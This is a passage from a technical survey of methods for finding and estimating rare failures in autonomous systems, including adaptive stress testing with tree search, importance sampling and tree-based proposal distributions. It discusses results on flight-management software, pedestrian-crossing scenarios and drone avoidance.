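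Moss and colleagues applied AST to the part of a commercial flight management system that predicts an aircraft's path from a list of waypoints. They searched for a software fault in which the length of a predicted turn disagreed with its geometry by more than a threshold. The search chose the waypoints and the wind. The predictor needs the complete list before it can run, so the search ran the predictor once, at the end of each pass, and backed up the score from there. Halfway through each simulation, the search also reused the best move found so far. Moss and colleagues mention an earlier application of AST to a trajectory planner in which the disturbances were sensor noise.

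Each method had 5,000 runs. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly refits a sampling distribution to its best samples, served as a second baseline.

| Method | Failures in 5,000 runs | First failure at run |
|---|---|---|
| Routes from a navigation database | 0 | none |
| Plain Monte Carlo | 5 | 128 |
| Cross-entropy method | 24 | 249 |
| AST with MCTS | 4,394 | 61 |

The tree search found 4,394 failures, almost 900 times as many as the five that plain Monte Carlo found in 5,000 runs, but it reached its first failure only about twice as fast. Most of the 4,394 came from returning to failures it had already found. Moss and colleagues note that some differ only slightly, and many involve two identical waypoints in a row. The fault was also not especially rare, at about one failure per 1,000 ordinary runs.

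Unlike the standard score, the paper's score is log p − d for a harmless run and 100 times that for a failure, where d is negative and grows in magnitude with the severity of the fault. This favours severe failures as well as likely ones. If a fault is slight and its noise improbable, log p − d is negative, and multiplying by 100 can make the failure score worse than a harmless run. The paper reports that the failures found by tree search were also more likely than those found by the baselines. However, it defines relative likelihood as a ratio of two log-likelihoods, which could not plausibly be 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁶¹, the value listed for the cross-entropy method, so the comparison of likelihoods is best set aside.

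### Why rare failures defeat plain UCT

Both studies used a miss distance to guide the search. Without one, almost every pass returns the same penalty, and UCT cannot tell promising branches from hopeless ones. If every harmless run in the three-reading example receives a flat penalty of 20, three clean readings still score −20.03, but a glitch followed by two clean readings now scores −24.63. After one try of each branch, the clean one has the better score, which steers the search away from the failure. Koren and Kochenderfer describe this effect for AST in general. A mature system fails only after a series of unlikely disturbances, so rewarding likely ones leads the search away from failure until it has found a first failure.

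Averaging makes this worse. If a failure raises the score by 100 and one pass in a thousand through a branch ends in failure, the branch's average rises by just 0.1. With c at 100, a parent with 2,000 visits and a branch with 1,000, the exploration term is still about 8.7, so the failure has little effect on which branch the search selects.

The exploration constant is also hard to choose. It has to match the range of the scores, and one rare, extreme outcome can stretch that range a hundredfold. *Heuristics for Planning with Rare Catastrophic Events* (Kim, Gur and Kochenderfer, 2017) shows this on a problem with two options. The first normally costs about 30 and the second about 70, but either can cost 1,000. If the 1,000 cost never occurs, a constant of 50 works well, while a constant of 400 leads to many wasted plays on the worse option. If it occurs 10% of the time, a search with a constant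 of 50 picks the better option only about 60% of the time. The expected costs are then 127 and 163, a difference of 36, while the cost of a single play has a standard deviation of almost 300. In a tree, some nodes can lead to a catastrophe and others can't, so no single constant suits every node.

Kim and colleagues use tree search to plan how a vehicle can avoid catastrophes, whereas a tester tries to cause them. Both searches must handle rare, extreme scores, but an early catastrophe can steer a planner away from a good option, while an early failure draws a tester towards the branch that produced it. Their results are therefore evidence about branch selection, but don't show how much gain to expect in failure search.

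### Choosing branches differently

Kim and colleagues propose two replacements for the UCT rule. Adaptive UCB (A-UCB) keeps two exploration constants, one for ordinary rewards and one for catastrophic ones, and learns at each node which works better. The second extends Thompson sampling, which keeps a probability distribution over each option's value, draws one value from each, and takes the option with the highest draw. Their version models the rewards as a mixture of two Gaussians, one for ordinary outcomes and one for catastrophes, so it learns the chance of a catastrophe separately from its size.

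The search also uses splitting, a technique from rare-event simulation. The tester defines a series of levels, each closer to the costly failure than the last. Whenever a run reaches a level, the search makes several copies of it, continues each with fresh randomness and backs up their average result. More of the computing time then goes to situations close to failure.

In their largest test, a simulated drone flying among four others had lost its GPS signal and had to reach its waypoints or an emergency landing base. The penalty for violating another drone's safety margin was 10,000, and the reward for passing a waypoint was 100. The splitting levels were distances of 500 and 200 feet, with two copies at each.

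| Rule for choosing branches | Return compared with the mean of all six rules | Further gain from splitting |
|---|---|---|
| UCT, constant of 100 | −72% | 7% |
| UCT, constant of 10,000 | +17% | 8% |
| UCT, tuned constant | +18% | not reported |
| Ordinary Thompson sampling | −15% | 2% |
| A-UCB | +24% | 16% |
| Thompson sampling with a mixture | +28% | 12% |

Most of the new rules' advantage over UCT comes from avoiding an exploration constant that is far too small. They do only modestly better than UCT with a well-tuned constant, but they don't need the tuning. The pattern was the same on a grid with hidden mines. The new rules were ahead when the number of passes was limited, but every rule except UCT with the small constant eventually reached a similar result. Splitting increased the computing time by no more than 10%, but Kim and colleagues warn that its benefit depends on the choice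 of levels and copies.

### Guiding the search towards failure

The miss distance gives harmless runs different scores. This works if a smaller distance means that a failure is nearer. Lee and colleagues could rely on this for aircraft, but in the flight-management study the miss distance was a noisy indicator of how near a failure was. For the first 500 runs or so, the tree search did about as well as plain Monte Carlo.

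Koren and Kochenderfer tested search with and without the miss distance in the score. A car approaches a pedestrian at a crosswalk, and the search controls the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's readings of the pedestrian's position and velocity. In the easy version, the score includes the miss distance and average disturbances are enough to cause a collision, and all the methods found failures. The medium version removes the miss distance and starts the pedestrian further from the car's lane. MCTS still found failures, but an attacker trained by reinforcement learning did not. The hard version changes only the number of steps in the run, from 50 to 100, and MCTS failed too. Because the easy and medium versions also differ in starting position, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the miss distance. Comparing the medium and hard versions does show that a longer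 noise sequence hurts MCTS.

The method that succeeded on the hard version was Go-Explore, an algorithm known for solving an Atari game with very rare rewards. It keeps a pool of places it has visited and starts each run from one of them, rather than always from the root. Koren and Kochenderfer identify a place by the time step and a rounded version of the latest disturbance, so the search doesn't need access to the simulator's state. It returns to a place by replaying the stored disturbances. It is more likely to pick places that have a high estimated value or that it has rarely used. A place's estimated value is based on its best successor, whereas UCT backs up an average, which can hide a single good run.

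On the medium version, however, MCTS found more likely failures than Go-Explore. Starting from anywhere helps to reach a first failure in a long run but does little to find a more likely one. To do that, Koren and Kochenderfer use the backward algorithm, which takes a known failure and trains a neural network to choose the disturbances, first from the last step of the run, then from the step before it, and so on back to the start. This produced a more likely failure for every method that had found one. The training used batches ten times as large as those of the search, so part of the gain comes from extra computation.

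### Finding more than one kind of failure

Once a search finds a failure, the standard AST score rewards the search only for making that failure more likely. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Corso, Du and colleagues, 2019) used MCTS to find 25 failures in a scene with two cars and two pedestrians. In all 25, a pedestrian walked into or too close to a car that had already stopped.

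They then added a reward for failures that differ from those already found, measured by the average distance between matching points on the two trajectories. With the same number of passes, the search again returned 25 failures:

| Kind of failure | Standard score | With the reward for difference |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian approaches a stopped car | 25 | 15 |
| Car brakes too little for a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
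| Second car follows too closely | 0 | 6 |

The ten new failures are the ones that point to a fault in the driving policy. But the best run is no longer the most likely failure, and its score depends on what the search found earlier, so the averages in the tree partly reflect an out-of-date list of those findings. The reward also compares only paths, so two collisions on nearly the same path count as similar even if one comes from a position error and the other from a velocity error.

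A different addition to the score counts a collision only if the car behaved improperly according to Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that assign blame. Corso and colleagues (2019) tested it with a trained attacker instead of a tree. Under the standard score, the car was blameless in most collisions. Under the new one, in most collisions it behaved improperly for more than a quarter of the time steps. In one example, sensor noise kept the car from stopping for a pedestrian who had walked out in front of it. A search that controls only observation noise has less need for such rules because it can't make a pedestrian chase a car. It can still return the same failure 25 times, however.

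### Randomness that the search does not choose

The search described so far controls everything random in the simulator. If it does not control some random events, such as the behaviour of other drivers, each value in the tree has to average over them. Ordinary sampling will miss the events that matter if they are rare.

In *Importance Sampling for Online Planning under Uncertainty*, Luo, Bai and colleagues use importance sampling inside the tree. They start from DESPOT, a planner for robots with imperfect sensors, which draws K scenarios, each consisting of a starting state and a list of random numbers. Once a scenario is fixed, the robot's actions determine everything that happens. The tree stays small because it includes every possible action but only the observations that occur in some scenario. Their version, IS-DESPOT, draws the scenarios from an altered distribution q instead of the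 original distribution p. It multiplies the reward at each step by the probability ratio p/q for all the draws up to that step, then maximises the weighted average minus a penalty for large plans.

The best q for the starting state is proportional to its nominal probability times √(E² + Var), where E and Var are the mean and variance of the total reward from that state. E² + Var is the mean of the squared total reward, so this is Chen and Choe's square-root rule. Luo and colleagues estimate E and Var from 50,000 simulations run in advance. They group the states by a few hand-picked features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and take the mean and variance within each group.

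In the paper's simplest test, a tiger is behind the left door with probability 0.99 and behind the right door with probability 0.01, and opening the right door when the tiger is there gives a reward of −10,000. The simulated total reward has a mean of 4.36 and a variance of 7.34 if the tiger is on the left, and a mean of −65.84 and a variance of about 567,000 if it is on the right. The formula gives weights of 0.99 × 5.1 for the left and 0.01 × 756 for the right, so q places the tiger on the right 60% of the time instead of 1%. The altered planner was close to optimal with 32 scenarios, while ordinary DESPOT was still well below optimal with 500.

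On a larger task, in which a robot searches a field for landmines, importance sampling raised the average return from −11.1 to −3.5, mainly because the robot stepped on fewer mines. It made almost no difference on a rock-collecting task without rare, critical states.

Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the chosen plan can fall short of the best one. The error terms are proportional to the largest weight, which is the largest single-step ratio p/q raised to the power of the number of steps. If the ratio can reach 2 at each step and the tree is 20 steps deep, the largest weight is about a million. A useful guarantee would then need far more scenarios than the 500 used in most of their tests.

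Here too, the tree plans for a robot that is trying to avoid the rare event. In failure search, the observation noise would replace the robot's actions, and the altered distribution would apply to the other drivers or to the policy's own random choices. The learned distributions cover changes of state, and in the first version of the paper (2016), Luo and colleagues leave a distribution for observations to future work. This gap matters less in failure search because the search already chooses the observation noise.

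## How can a search tree be turned into a sampling distribution?

A proposal has to divide its draws among all routes to failure in proportion to their probability, whereas a search for the most likely failure concentrates on one route. Suppose one braking policy has all the failures of the earlier example: a single misreading with probability 4 × 10⁻⁵, and 100 sequences of smaller errors with probability 10⁻⁶ each. The first noise value determines which group a run can still reach. The search returns the misreading because it is the most probable single failure. But the 100 sequences together make up 71% of the failure probability, so the zero-variance proposal takes their branch in 71% of its runs.

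If the tester scores each branch by its most likely failure and samples in proportion to the scores, the branch with the 100 sequences gets only one run in 41. The importance weights correct for this, but getting the error down to 10% then takes about 2,000 runs instead of one, even if the sampler divides the branch's runs evenly among the 100 sequences. Canévet, Jose and Fleuret (2016) also point out, in *Importance Sampling Tree for Large-scale Empirical Expectation*, that finding the best leaf of a tree and sampling all leaves by weight are very different goals when many light leaves carry much of the total weight.

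### Sums in place of maxima

*Approximate Inference in Discrete Distributions with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Buesing, Heess and Weber, 2019) changed MCTS so that it adds up probability. Its algorithm, TreeSample, builds a distribution roughly proportional to a function of several discrete variables that takes a lot of compute to evaluate. For failure estimation, the function is p(x)F(x) and the target is the zero-variance proposal q*.

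TreeSample treats sampling as a decision problem. A sampler π picks the noise values one at a time. At each step it earns log p(x | h), minus the logarithm of the probability with which it picked x, and at the end it earns log F. The subtracted term rewards the sampler for spreading its choices. Its average over a whole run is the entropy of π, a measure of spread, which is why the literature calls this a maximum-entropy decision problem. The average total reward is

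E[log p(x) + log F(x) − log π(x)] = log μ − KL(π ‖ q*)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only if they are identical. The best possible sampler is therefore q*, and its average reward is log μ.

In the three-reading example, a sampler that always glitches at readings 1 and 2 scores log 10⁻⁴ = −9.21, with nothing added for spread. The ideal sampler takes that route 50.25% of the time and the other route the rest of the time. Its average log-probability is slightly lower, at −9.22, but its spread adds 0.69, for a total of −8.52. This total is the logarithm of the failure probability, 1.99 × 10⁻⁴.

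To find the best sampler, the tree stores for each branch

Q(h, x) = log p(x | h) + L(h, x)

where L is the logarithm of the failure probability from that point on. The backup computes L for the parent:

L(h) = log Σₓ exp Q(h, x)

This is the soft-Bellman equation, and the operation on the right is called log-sum-exp. The equation is the earlier rule V(h) = Σₓ p(x | h)V(h, x) written in logarithms, which keep products of hundreds of small probabilities within a computer's numerical range. At the root of the three-reading tree, the two branches have Q values of −9.21 and −9.22. Log-sum-exp gives the root a value of −8.52, whereas a maximum would give −9.21 and an average about −9.22.

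To draw a sample, TreeSample starts at the root and picks each value with probability

q(x | h) = exp Q(h, x) / Σₓ′ exp Q(h, x′)

This formula is the softmax. With exact values it reproduces the ideal step-by-step rule, p(x | h)V(h, x)/V(h).

### Growing the tree

Each pass of TreeSample goes down the tree, adds one node, gives that node's children default values instead of running a simulation, and runs the soft-Bellman backup along the path to the root. A sample that leaves the tree also continues with the default values. In failure testing, a natural default is log p(x | h) plus a constant guess at the log failure probability, so that the sampler draws nominal noise outside the tree.

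On the way down, the search adds an exploration bonus to Q, much as UCT does. Buesing and colleagues multiply the bonus by the default value, or by a small positive constant if the default is smaller. Log-probabilities are never positive, so in failure testing the constant would always apply and the bonus would ignore the defaults. The related rule PUCT, as *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2025) gives it, avoids this problem:

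Q(h, x) + c π_b(x | h) √N(h) / (1 + N(h, x))

Here π_b is a reference policy, and a tester could use p or a wider noise distribution in its place.

Once the search has evaluated every sequence below a node, the value of that node is exact. TreeSample marks such nodes and doesn't visit them again, since the function is deterministic and would return the same values. Once the whole tree is complete, the sampler draws exactly from q*. For three readings this takes at most eight sequences. For the F-16, with each of its 1,200 noise components rounded to one of ten values, it would take 10¹²⁰⁰ sequences. In practice the tree is always partial, and the quality of the proposal depends on which sequences the search has evaluated.

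### Tests on small distributions

Buesing and colleagues tested TreeSample on factor graphs, distributions defined as a product of functions of a few variables each. They compared it with two standard methods that also build a sample one variable at a time. Sequential importance sampling draws and weights each sample separately. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps a population of partial samples and repeatedly copies the promising ones. They ran each method on 1,000 random distributions of each type, with 10,000 evaluations per distribution. The numbers are KL divergences from the sampler to the target, so lower is better. The last two rows leave out an unknown constant, so only differences within a row are meaningful.

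| Target | Sequential importance sampling | SMC | TreeSample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of linked variables | 11.61 | 1.94 | 0.53 |
| Chain, variables in shuffled order | 9.23 | 7.08 | 3.41 |
| Random graph, 10 variables with 5 values | −21.97 | −24.09 | −28.89 |
| Random graph, 20 binary variables | −31.70 | −35.90 | −38.70 |

On the chains, SMC needed about thirty times as many evaluations to match TreeSample. The shuffled chains contain dead ends that show up only several variables later, and SMC can't go back to a partial sample that it has dropped. TreeSample did worse than SMC when there were few variables, each with very many values. It also has more overhead per evaluation, so it is useful mainly when each evaluation takes a lot of computation, as in a driving simulator.

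The results in the table are weaker evidence about failure estimation than they appear. The KL divergence from the sampler to the target penalises a sampler only lightly for missing part of the target's probability. A sampler that matched the target perfectly on 59% of its probability and never produced the other 41% would also score 0.53, but its estimate of μ would be 41% too low. Buesing and colleagues note that the SMC baseline's entropy is capped because it returns a finite list of samples, so some of TreeSample's lead may come from that cap. They didn't test how accurately either method estimates a sum such as μ.

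### Why the failure score needs smoothing

A harmless run has F = 0, so log F is minus infinity. This value is correct for a sequence that TreeSample has evaluated completely, because the ideal proposal never draws harmless runs. But it gives no information about neighbouring sequences, so the search rules out harmless sequences one at a time.

A tree that estimates branch values from simulated runs has a worse problem, because it can permanently exclude branches that contain failures. If the first few runs through a branch are harmless, its estimated value is minus infinity and its softmax probability is zero, so the proposal never samples it again. Until the search finds its first failure, every branch has a value of minus infinity and the softmax is 0/0. *Diffusion Tree Sampling* (Jain, Sareen and colleagues, 2025) proves that its tree sampler converges to the target distribution, but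 only for bounded scores, and log F is unbounded.

The remedy is to replace F with a score that falls gradually as the miss distance d grows, such as exp(−βd), where d is zero for a failure. The tree then approximates a distribution proportional to p(x)exp(−βd). This smoothing changes only the sampling distribution, because the weighted estimate still uses the true F.

For the three readings, let d be the number of glitches still missing from a row of two. The constant β then sets the factor by which each missing glitch reduces the score. If the tree's values are exact, the results are:

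| Factor per missing glitch | Share of runs that fail | Runs for a 10% error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.5% | 6,400 |
| 0.01 | 34% | 200 |
| 0.001 | 87% | 15 |

A steep score makes a better proposal but guides the search less well, because near misses score almost as low as ordinary runs. If the tree stores d for each run, the tester can search with a gentle score and then recompute all the values with a steeper one, without doing any new runs. To estimate the expected cost, the tester replaces −βd with log(C + ε), where the small constant ε keeps the score finite when C = 0.

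### Counting p once

TreeSample lists every possible noise value at a node, so Q has to include log p(x | h). If the children are instead sampled from p, Q doesn't need this term, because more probable values already appear more often. Jain and colleagues use such a tree for diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many small random steps. Their backup takes the logarithm of the average of exp(value) over the children, without a factor of p.

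A tester who draws children from p and also adds log p to the score, as adaptive stress testing does, counts p twice, so the resulting proposal favours probable noise too strongly. Levy, Jain and colleagues (2026) describe a similar double count in *Diffusion Tree Sampling for Inference Time Adaptation of Crystal Generative Models*. They wanted to draw children from a second model that was better at producing crystals with a given property, while keeping the target defined by the original model. To correct the double count, they apply the ratio p/g to each child, where g is the distribution the child was drawn from, both in the backup and when choosing among children. In failure search, this correction lets the tester draw new children from a wider noise distribution without distorting the target.

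### Visit counts

In a finished MCTS tree, each branch's share of its parent's visits is N(h, x)/N(h), and these shares add up to one, so they can be read as a distribution. More search makes them worse for sampling, because UCT assigns visits to find the best branch.

In the braking policy with 101 failures, suppose the search scores runs by log-probability, each branch's average has settled at its best score, and c is 10. The branch with the single misreading then has a value of −10.13, and the branch with the 100 sequences has a value of −13.82. UCT sends about 58 of the first 10,000 passes down the second branch, but only about 100 of the first million. That branch's share of the passes falls from 0.6% to 0.01%, although it holds 71% of the failure probability. A proposal built from the counts after 10,000 passes needs about 8,700 runs for a 10% error. One built from the counts after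 a million passes needs about 510,000, which is not far below the 714,000 that plain Monte Carlo needs. PUCT has the same flaw, although the lower-valued branch's share falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/√N.

Visit counts can serve as a sampling distribution if the search picks each child at random, with probability proportional to its estimated share of the target. Jain and colleagues select children this way, so the visits follow the target in the long run. TreeSample instead uses visit counts only to decide where the tree grows, and takes the branch probabilities from Q.

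### Estimating the weight below each branch

The Importance Sampling Tree of Canévet and colleagues estimates the sums directly. It is a binary tree with a positive weight at each leaf, and the aim is to sample each leaf with probability proportional to its weight. Each sample starts at the root and moves to a random child at each node, so the probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path. If a sample passing through a node reaches a leaf of weight 6, and the chance of reaching that leaf from the node was 0.1, it gives an estimate of 6/0.1 = 60 for the total weight below the node. The method averages these estimates for each node and sets the probability of choosing each child in proportion to its average. Until both children have a minimum number of samples, it uses the number of leaves below each child instead.

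Canévet and colleagues used the tree to pick training examples for neural networks and to speed up a classifier. On an artificial task with a finely curved boundary between two classes, a network trained on examples from the tree had a test error of 0.62%, compared with 2.64% for uniform sampling. They tested the classifier on a data set with 105,492 stored examples, of which only about 100 affect a typical decision. There, the tree reached a low error with far fewer calculations than the exact sum. On two other data sets, where the weight was less concentrated in a few examples, the tree took about twice as many calculations as the exact sum.

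The paper appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and its reviews are public. One of the three reviewers wrote that the successful data set looked almost hand-picked, and suspected that the tree might overfit to its early results. All three were concerned that the tree's structure has to be designed for each problem, and one noted that no theory guides these design choices.

For failure testing, the worry about early results is the most serious. Every leaf in the paper's applications has a positive weight, so no estimate is ever zero, but a harmless run in failure testing has a weight of zero. If one run in 1,000 through a branch fails, ten runs will show no failure 99% of the time. The branch would then be given a probability of zero and never be sampled again. A smoothed score or a minimum probability for each branch prevents this.

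### A stored noise value has no probability

When the noise is continuous, progressive widening limits the number of values stored at each node, to about 130 with the settings of Moss and colleagues. The probability that nominal noise exactly matches a stored value is zero, or 130 in 4.3 billion (3 × 10⁻⁸) if the children are 32-bit random seeds. A proposal that replays only stored values can therefore estimate only the failure probability of that tiny set.

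Adding some nominal draws to the proposal doesn't solve the problem. A stored value has positive probability under the proposal but zero under p, so its importance weight is zero. The estimate then comes entirely from the nominal draws, which makes it plain Monte Carlo with fewer runs. The tree sampler of Jain and colleagues is also restricted to trajectories already in the tree. That is acceptable for generating good images, but not for estimating μ.

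Each child therefore has to stand for a region of noise values, or carry a density spread around its stored value. *Inference Trees* (Rainforth, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) uses regions. It computes each random number from a number u that is uniform between 0 and 1, usually by applying the inverse of the cumulative distribution function. For Gaussian noise, u = 0.5 corresponds to an error of zero and u above 0.99 to an error of more than 2.33 standard deviations. Each node is a box of u values, and its nominal probability P is the length of the box, or its volume if there are several random numbers.

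This makes the importance weight very easy to compute. Suppose that the proposal picks a box with probability r and then draws u uniformly inside it. The density of the noise under q is then r/P times its density under p, so the weight for that step is

p/q = P / r

If the upper box has P = 0.01 and the proposal picks it half the time, every draw from it has a weight of 0.02.

The number of runs needed depends on where the cuts are. In the three-reading example, let a glitch be an error above 2.33 standard deviations. If the cut is at 2.33, the tree is the same as before and one run gives the exact answer. If the cut is at 2, the upper box has a probability of 0.023 and only 44% of the draws from it are glitches. A proposal that always puts two readings in a row in the upper box then produces a failure in about 19% of its runs. It needs about 410 runs for a 10% error, compared with 500,000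 for plain Monte Carlo.

A box also covers many slightly different histories, and a neural network may respond differently to two readings from the same box, so one simulation is not enough to judge the box. Boxes of random seeds are useless because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated noise. The tester therefore has to be able to set the noise directly, or set the uniform random numbers from which the simulator generates it.

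### How to divide runs among boxes

Inference Trees don't sample boxes in proportion to their share of the target. Rainforth and colleagues show that a box whose weights vary needs extra runs, and use

√(ω² + (1 + κ)σ²)

where ω is the total target probability in the box, σ² is the variance of the weights there, and κ depends on what the tester wants to estimate. With κ = 0, the expression is the square root of the average squared weight. For a box with nominal probability P in which a share f of nominal runs fails, this equals P√f, the square-root rule that Uesato and colleagues derived for outcomes the tester doesn't control. The rule applies here because everything that happens after the last branch of the tree is random as far as the tree is concerned.

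The paper's search also looks for failure modes it has missed. It fits a bell curve to the logarithms of the weights in each box and estimates the chance that a large further sample would contain an exceptionally large weight. Boxes where this chance is high get more runs. In a test with 24 modes, each occupying less than 10⁻¹⁰ of an eight-dimensional space, the full method found all of them with 80 million evaluations. A version without this exploration term typically found two or three, although its effective sample size (the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative) was very high. If all the weights are zero, there are no logarithms to fit, so a tester would need the smoothed score here as well.

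*Tree pyramidal adaptive importance sampling* (Felip, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2019) places the boxes in the original space instead of the space of u. Its proposal is a weighted mixture of uniform or normal densities, one for each leaf. In one dimension, 100 of its samples matched the target more closely than 1,000 samples from the other methods tested, but all the methods did poorly in higher dimensions. Each split halves the box along every dimension, so a split in K dimensions creates 2ᴷ boxes, or 64 for the six noise numbers of a single F-16 time step. Inference Trees avoid this growth by cutting one dimension at a time.

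The method of Felip and colleagues also needs a bounded space, and Gaussian noise has no bounds. About 7% of nominal F-16 runs have at least one of their 1,200 noise values beyond four standard deviations. If the tester cut the noise off there and used uniform densities in the boxes, the proposal could never produce those runs, and the test would miss the largest sensor errors. Normal densities reach beyond the limit, but they overlap, so a draw could have come from several children. After a few steps, its density is a sum over many paths through the tree, whereas boxes that don't overlap give each run a single path.

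### Training a network on the tree

A search tree can't use value estimates from one branch to improve those in another. Buesing and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict the Q values of finished trees, and used its predictions as the default values for the next search. The network can also replace the tree, since the softmax of its outputs is a complete sampling distribution with a known probability for every draw.

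On a single graph with 20 binary variables, the network lowered the KL divergence by 3.63 compared with TreeSample alone. Without any further search, it lowered the divergence by 3.61, so it had stored nearly everything the search had found. This took about 1,500 searches of 2,500 evaluations each, or 3.75 million evaluations, while evaluating the entire tree takes only about 2.1 million. The result shows that a network can store a tree, but not that doing so saves evaluations on a single problem.

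The saving comes from reusing the trained network on new problems. A network that takes the structure of the graph as input lowered the divergence by 2.23 on graphs outside its training set. In failure testing, the network could similarly be trained on some starting situations and used for sampling in others, or reused on the next version of the policy. The importance weights correct for poor predictions because a softmax gives every noise value some probability. For continuous noise, the network would need to output a density, such as the mean and spread of a Gaussian at each step.

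### From search to a frozen tree

The following procedure combines these ideas for a policy under observation noise. None of the works above applied tree-based sampling to such a policy.

1. Fix the nominal distribution, the starting state and the cost threshold. Choose the time steps at which the tree may branch. Levy and colleagues branch only at regularly spaced steps, which keeps the tree small. For the F-16, the steps just before the pull-up would be a sensible choice.
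2. Write each noise number as a function of a uniform number u, and start with one box from 0 to 1.
3. Search with a smoothed score. Store the values of u, the miss distance and the cost of every run. Split a box where the values on the two sides of the cut lead to clearly different scores.
4. When the boxes are settled, estimate the share f of nominal runs that fail for each complete path through the tree. Use new runs with nominal noise inside the boxes and after the last branch, or reweight the search runs, which the search has steered. If no run failed, use a small positive value for f.
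5. Give each path the value P√f, where P is the product of its box probabilities. For the expected cost, use P times the square root of the average squared cost. Add these values up towards the root.
6. Divide the value of each child by the value of its parent to get the branch probability r. Raise very small values of r to a fixed minimum and rescale, or protect the estimate with a defensive mixture, which draws a fixed share of the runs from p.
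7. Freeze the tree. From this point on, no result may change the boxes or the branch probabilities.
8. Draw new runs. At each branching step, pick a box with probability r and draw u uniformly inside it. Use nominal noise everywhere else. Record r and P at each branch, because the density of the run's noise under the proposal is p(x) multiplied by the product of all the ratios r/P.

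## Which weights make the estimate correct on average?

The last step of that procedure draws new runs, even though the search has already produced thousands, because the share of search runs that fail is not a failure probability. In the three-reading example, 800 of 1,000 search runs might fail, while the true failure probability is 1.99 × 10⁻⁴. The share would then be about 4,000 times too high, and a longer search would raise it further because UCT keeps returning to a failure it has found, as it did in the flight-management study.

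Importance weights correct for altered sampling, but they don't fix the estimate from the search runs because UCT doesn't choose branches at random. Given the values stored in the tree, it takes the best-scoring branch with probability 1 and every other branch with probability 0. If the tester uses 1 as the sampling probability, each failing run's weight is its own nominal probability, about 10⁻⁴. The weighted average then still depends on how often the search repeated itself. It is 8 × 10⁻⁵ with 800 failures in 1,000 runs, and would be 5 × 10⁻⁵ with 500.

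Computing the weight from some other distribution doesn't help either. *Doubly Robust Monte Carlo Tree Search* selects moves inside the tree with the PUCT rule, which always takes the highest score, but its importance ratios divide by the probabilities of a separate reference policy. Those ratios are correct only for moves drawn from the reference policy. The method is meant to improve play, and it won 88% of tic-tac-toe games against standard MCTS at 100 simulations per move. A game-playing program can still choose the best move from biased estimates if that move ranks highest, but in failure estimation the bias makes the reported rate wrong.

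The search passes also depend on one another, because earlier results guide each pass. The usual formula for the standard error assumes independent observations, so it doesn't apply.

### Freezing the tree

The tester can avoid both problems by freezing the tree, turning it into a proposal q and drawing new runs at random from q. This is ordinary importance sampling, so the weighted score of the new runs is μ on average. That holds for any tree the search produces, so it also holds on average over all of them, although a poor tree makes the estimate noisier.

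The only requirement is that q(x) be positive wherever p(x)F(x) is positive, which is called the support condition. A tree that always puts glitches at readings 1 and 2 violates it. Every run then fails with a weight of 10⁻⁴, so the estimate is 10⁻⁴, about half the true value. The estimate has zero variance, so nothing in the data shows that a route to failure is missing.

*Error Bounds for Importance Sampling with Estimated Proposal Distributions* (Aeckerle-Willems, Klebanov and Weissmann, 2026) analyses this two-stage design in general, using a first sample of size N only to build the proposal and a second sample of size n only to estimate. In its bounds, the sampling error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, and the mismatch between the proposal and its target is a separate term that depends on N. The theory also covers first samples that target the zero-variance proposal or a smoothed version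 of it, as a failure search does. But the explicit rates are for kernel density estimates, which place a small bump of probability around each point in the first sample, and the numerical example has one dimension. A tester can't use these rates to decide how to divide a budget between growing a tree and sampling from it.

### Updating the proposal while sampling

A frozen tree learns nothing from the runs it produces. The tester can keep updating it if each run's weight uses the proposal that was in force when the run began:

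μ̂ = (1/N) Σⱼ F(xⱼ) · p(xⱼ) / qⱼ₋₁(xⱼ)

Here qⱼ₋₁ may depend in any way on runs 1 to j − 1, but not on run j. Delyon and Portier (2018), in *Asymptotic optimality of adaptive importance sampling*, prove that this estimate is unbiased if every proposal satisfies the support condition. Given everything that happened before run j, the run's weighted score averages μ, as it does for a frozen tree, so its error averages zero. A running total of such errors is called a martingale. This also makes the errors of different runs uncorrelated, so their variances add.

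Delyon and Portier also show that if the proposal converges and the weights are not too extreme, the estimate has the same long-run variance as one that used the final proposal from the start. In their experiments, frequent small updates worked better than rare large ones for the same number of evaluations.

To use this result, the search has to pick branches at random with known probabilities, for example by softmax with a minimum probability for each branch, which rules out UCT. The tester also has to store the density of each draw before updating the tree. Suppose the first run comes from the proposal that glitches half the time at every reading. If the run fails, the tester changes the tree so that it always takes that route, then weights the run by the new tree instead of the one that generated the run. The weight is about 10⁻⁴ for either route, when it should be 4 × 10⁻⁴ or 7.92 × 10⁻⁴.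 The first run then gives an average estimate of 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, less than a fifth of the true value.

The number of runs must not depend on the results either. If a tester makes ordinary runs until the first failure, at run N, and reports 1/N, the estimate in this example averages 8.5 times the true failure probability.

Early batches come from a poor proposal, so it makes sense to give them less weight. Weighting each batch by the inverse of its measured variance is risky when failures are rare, because a batch without a failure has an estimate and a measured variance of zero, and would receive infinite weight. Owen and Zhou (2020), in *The Square Root Rule for Adaptive Importance Sampling*, instead weight the k-th batch in proportion to √k. These weights are fixed in advance, so the combined estimate stays unbiased.

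### Combining several proposals

A tester may have several frozen trees, perhaps one for each failure mode. Suppose tree A always produces two glitches at the start, and tree B always produces a clean reading followed by two glitches. Used alone, tree A gives an estimate of 10⁻⁴ and tree B gives 0.99 × 10⁻⁴. Averaging the two estimates gives half the true value, because each tree covers only one of the two routes to failure.

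The balance heuristic solves this by treating all the runs as one sample from a mixture. If nₖ of the n runs come from proposal qₖ, the weight of a run is

w(x) = p(x) / Σₖ (nₖ/n) qₖ(x)

A run's weight does not depend on which tree produced it. With 50 runs from each tree, the mixture gives each route a probability of 0.5. The weights are 2 × 10⁻⁴ and 1.98 × 10⁻⁴, and their average is exactly 1.99 × 10⁻⁴. Only the mixture has to satisfy the support condition, so each failure only has to be reachable by at least one tree.

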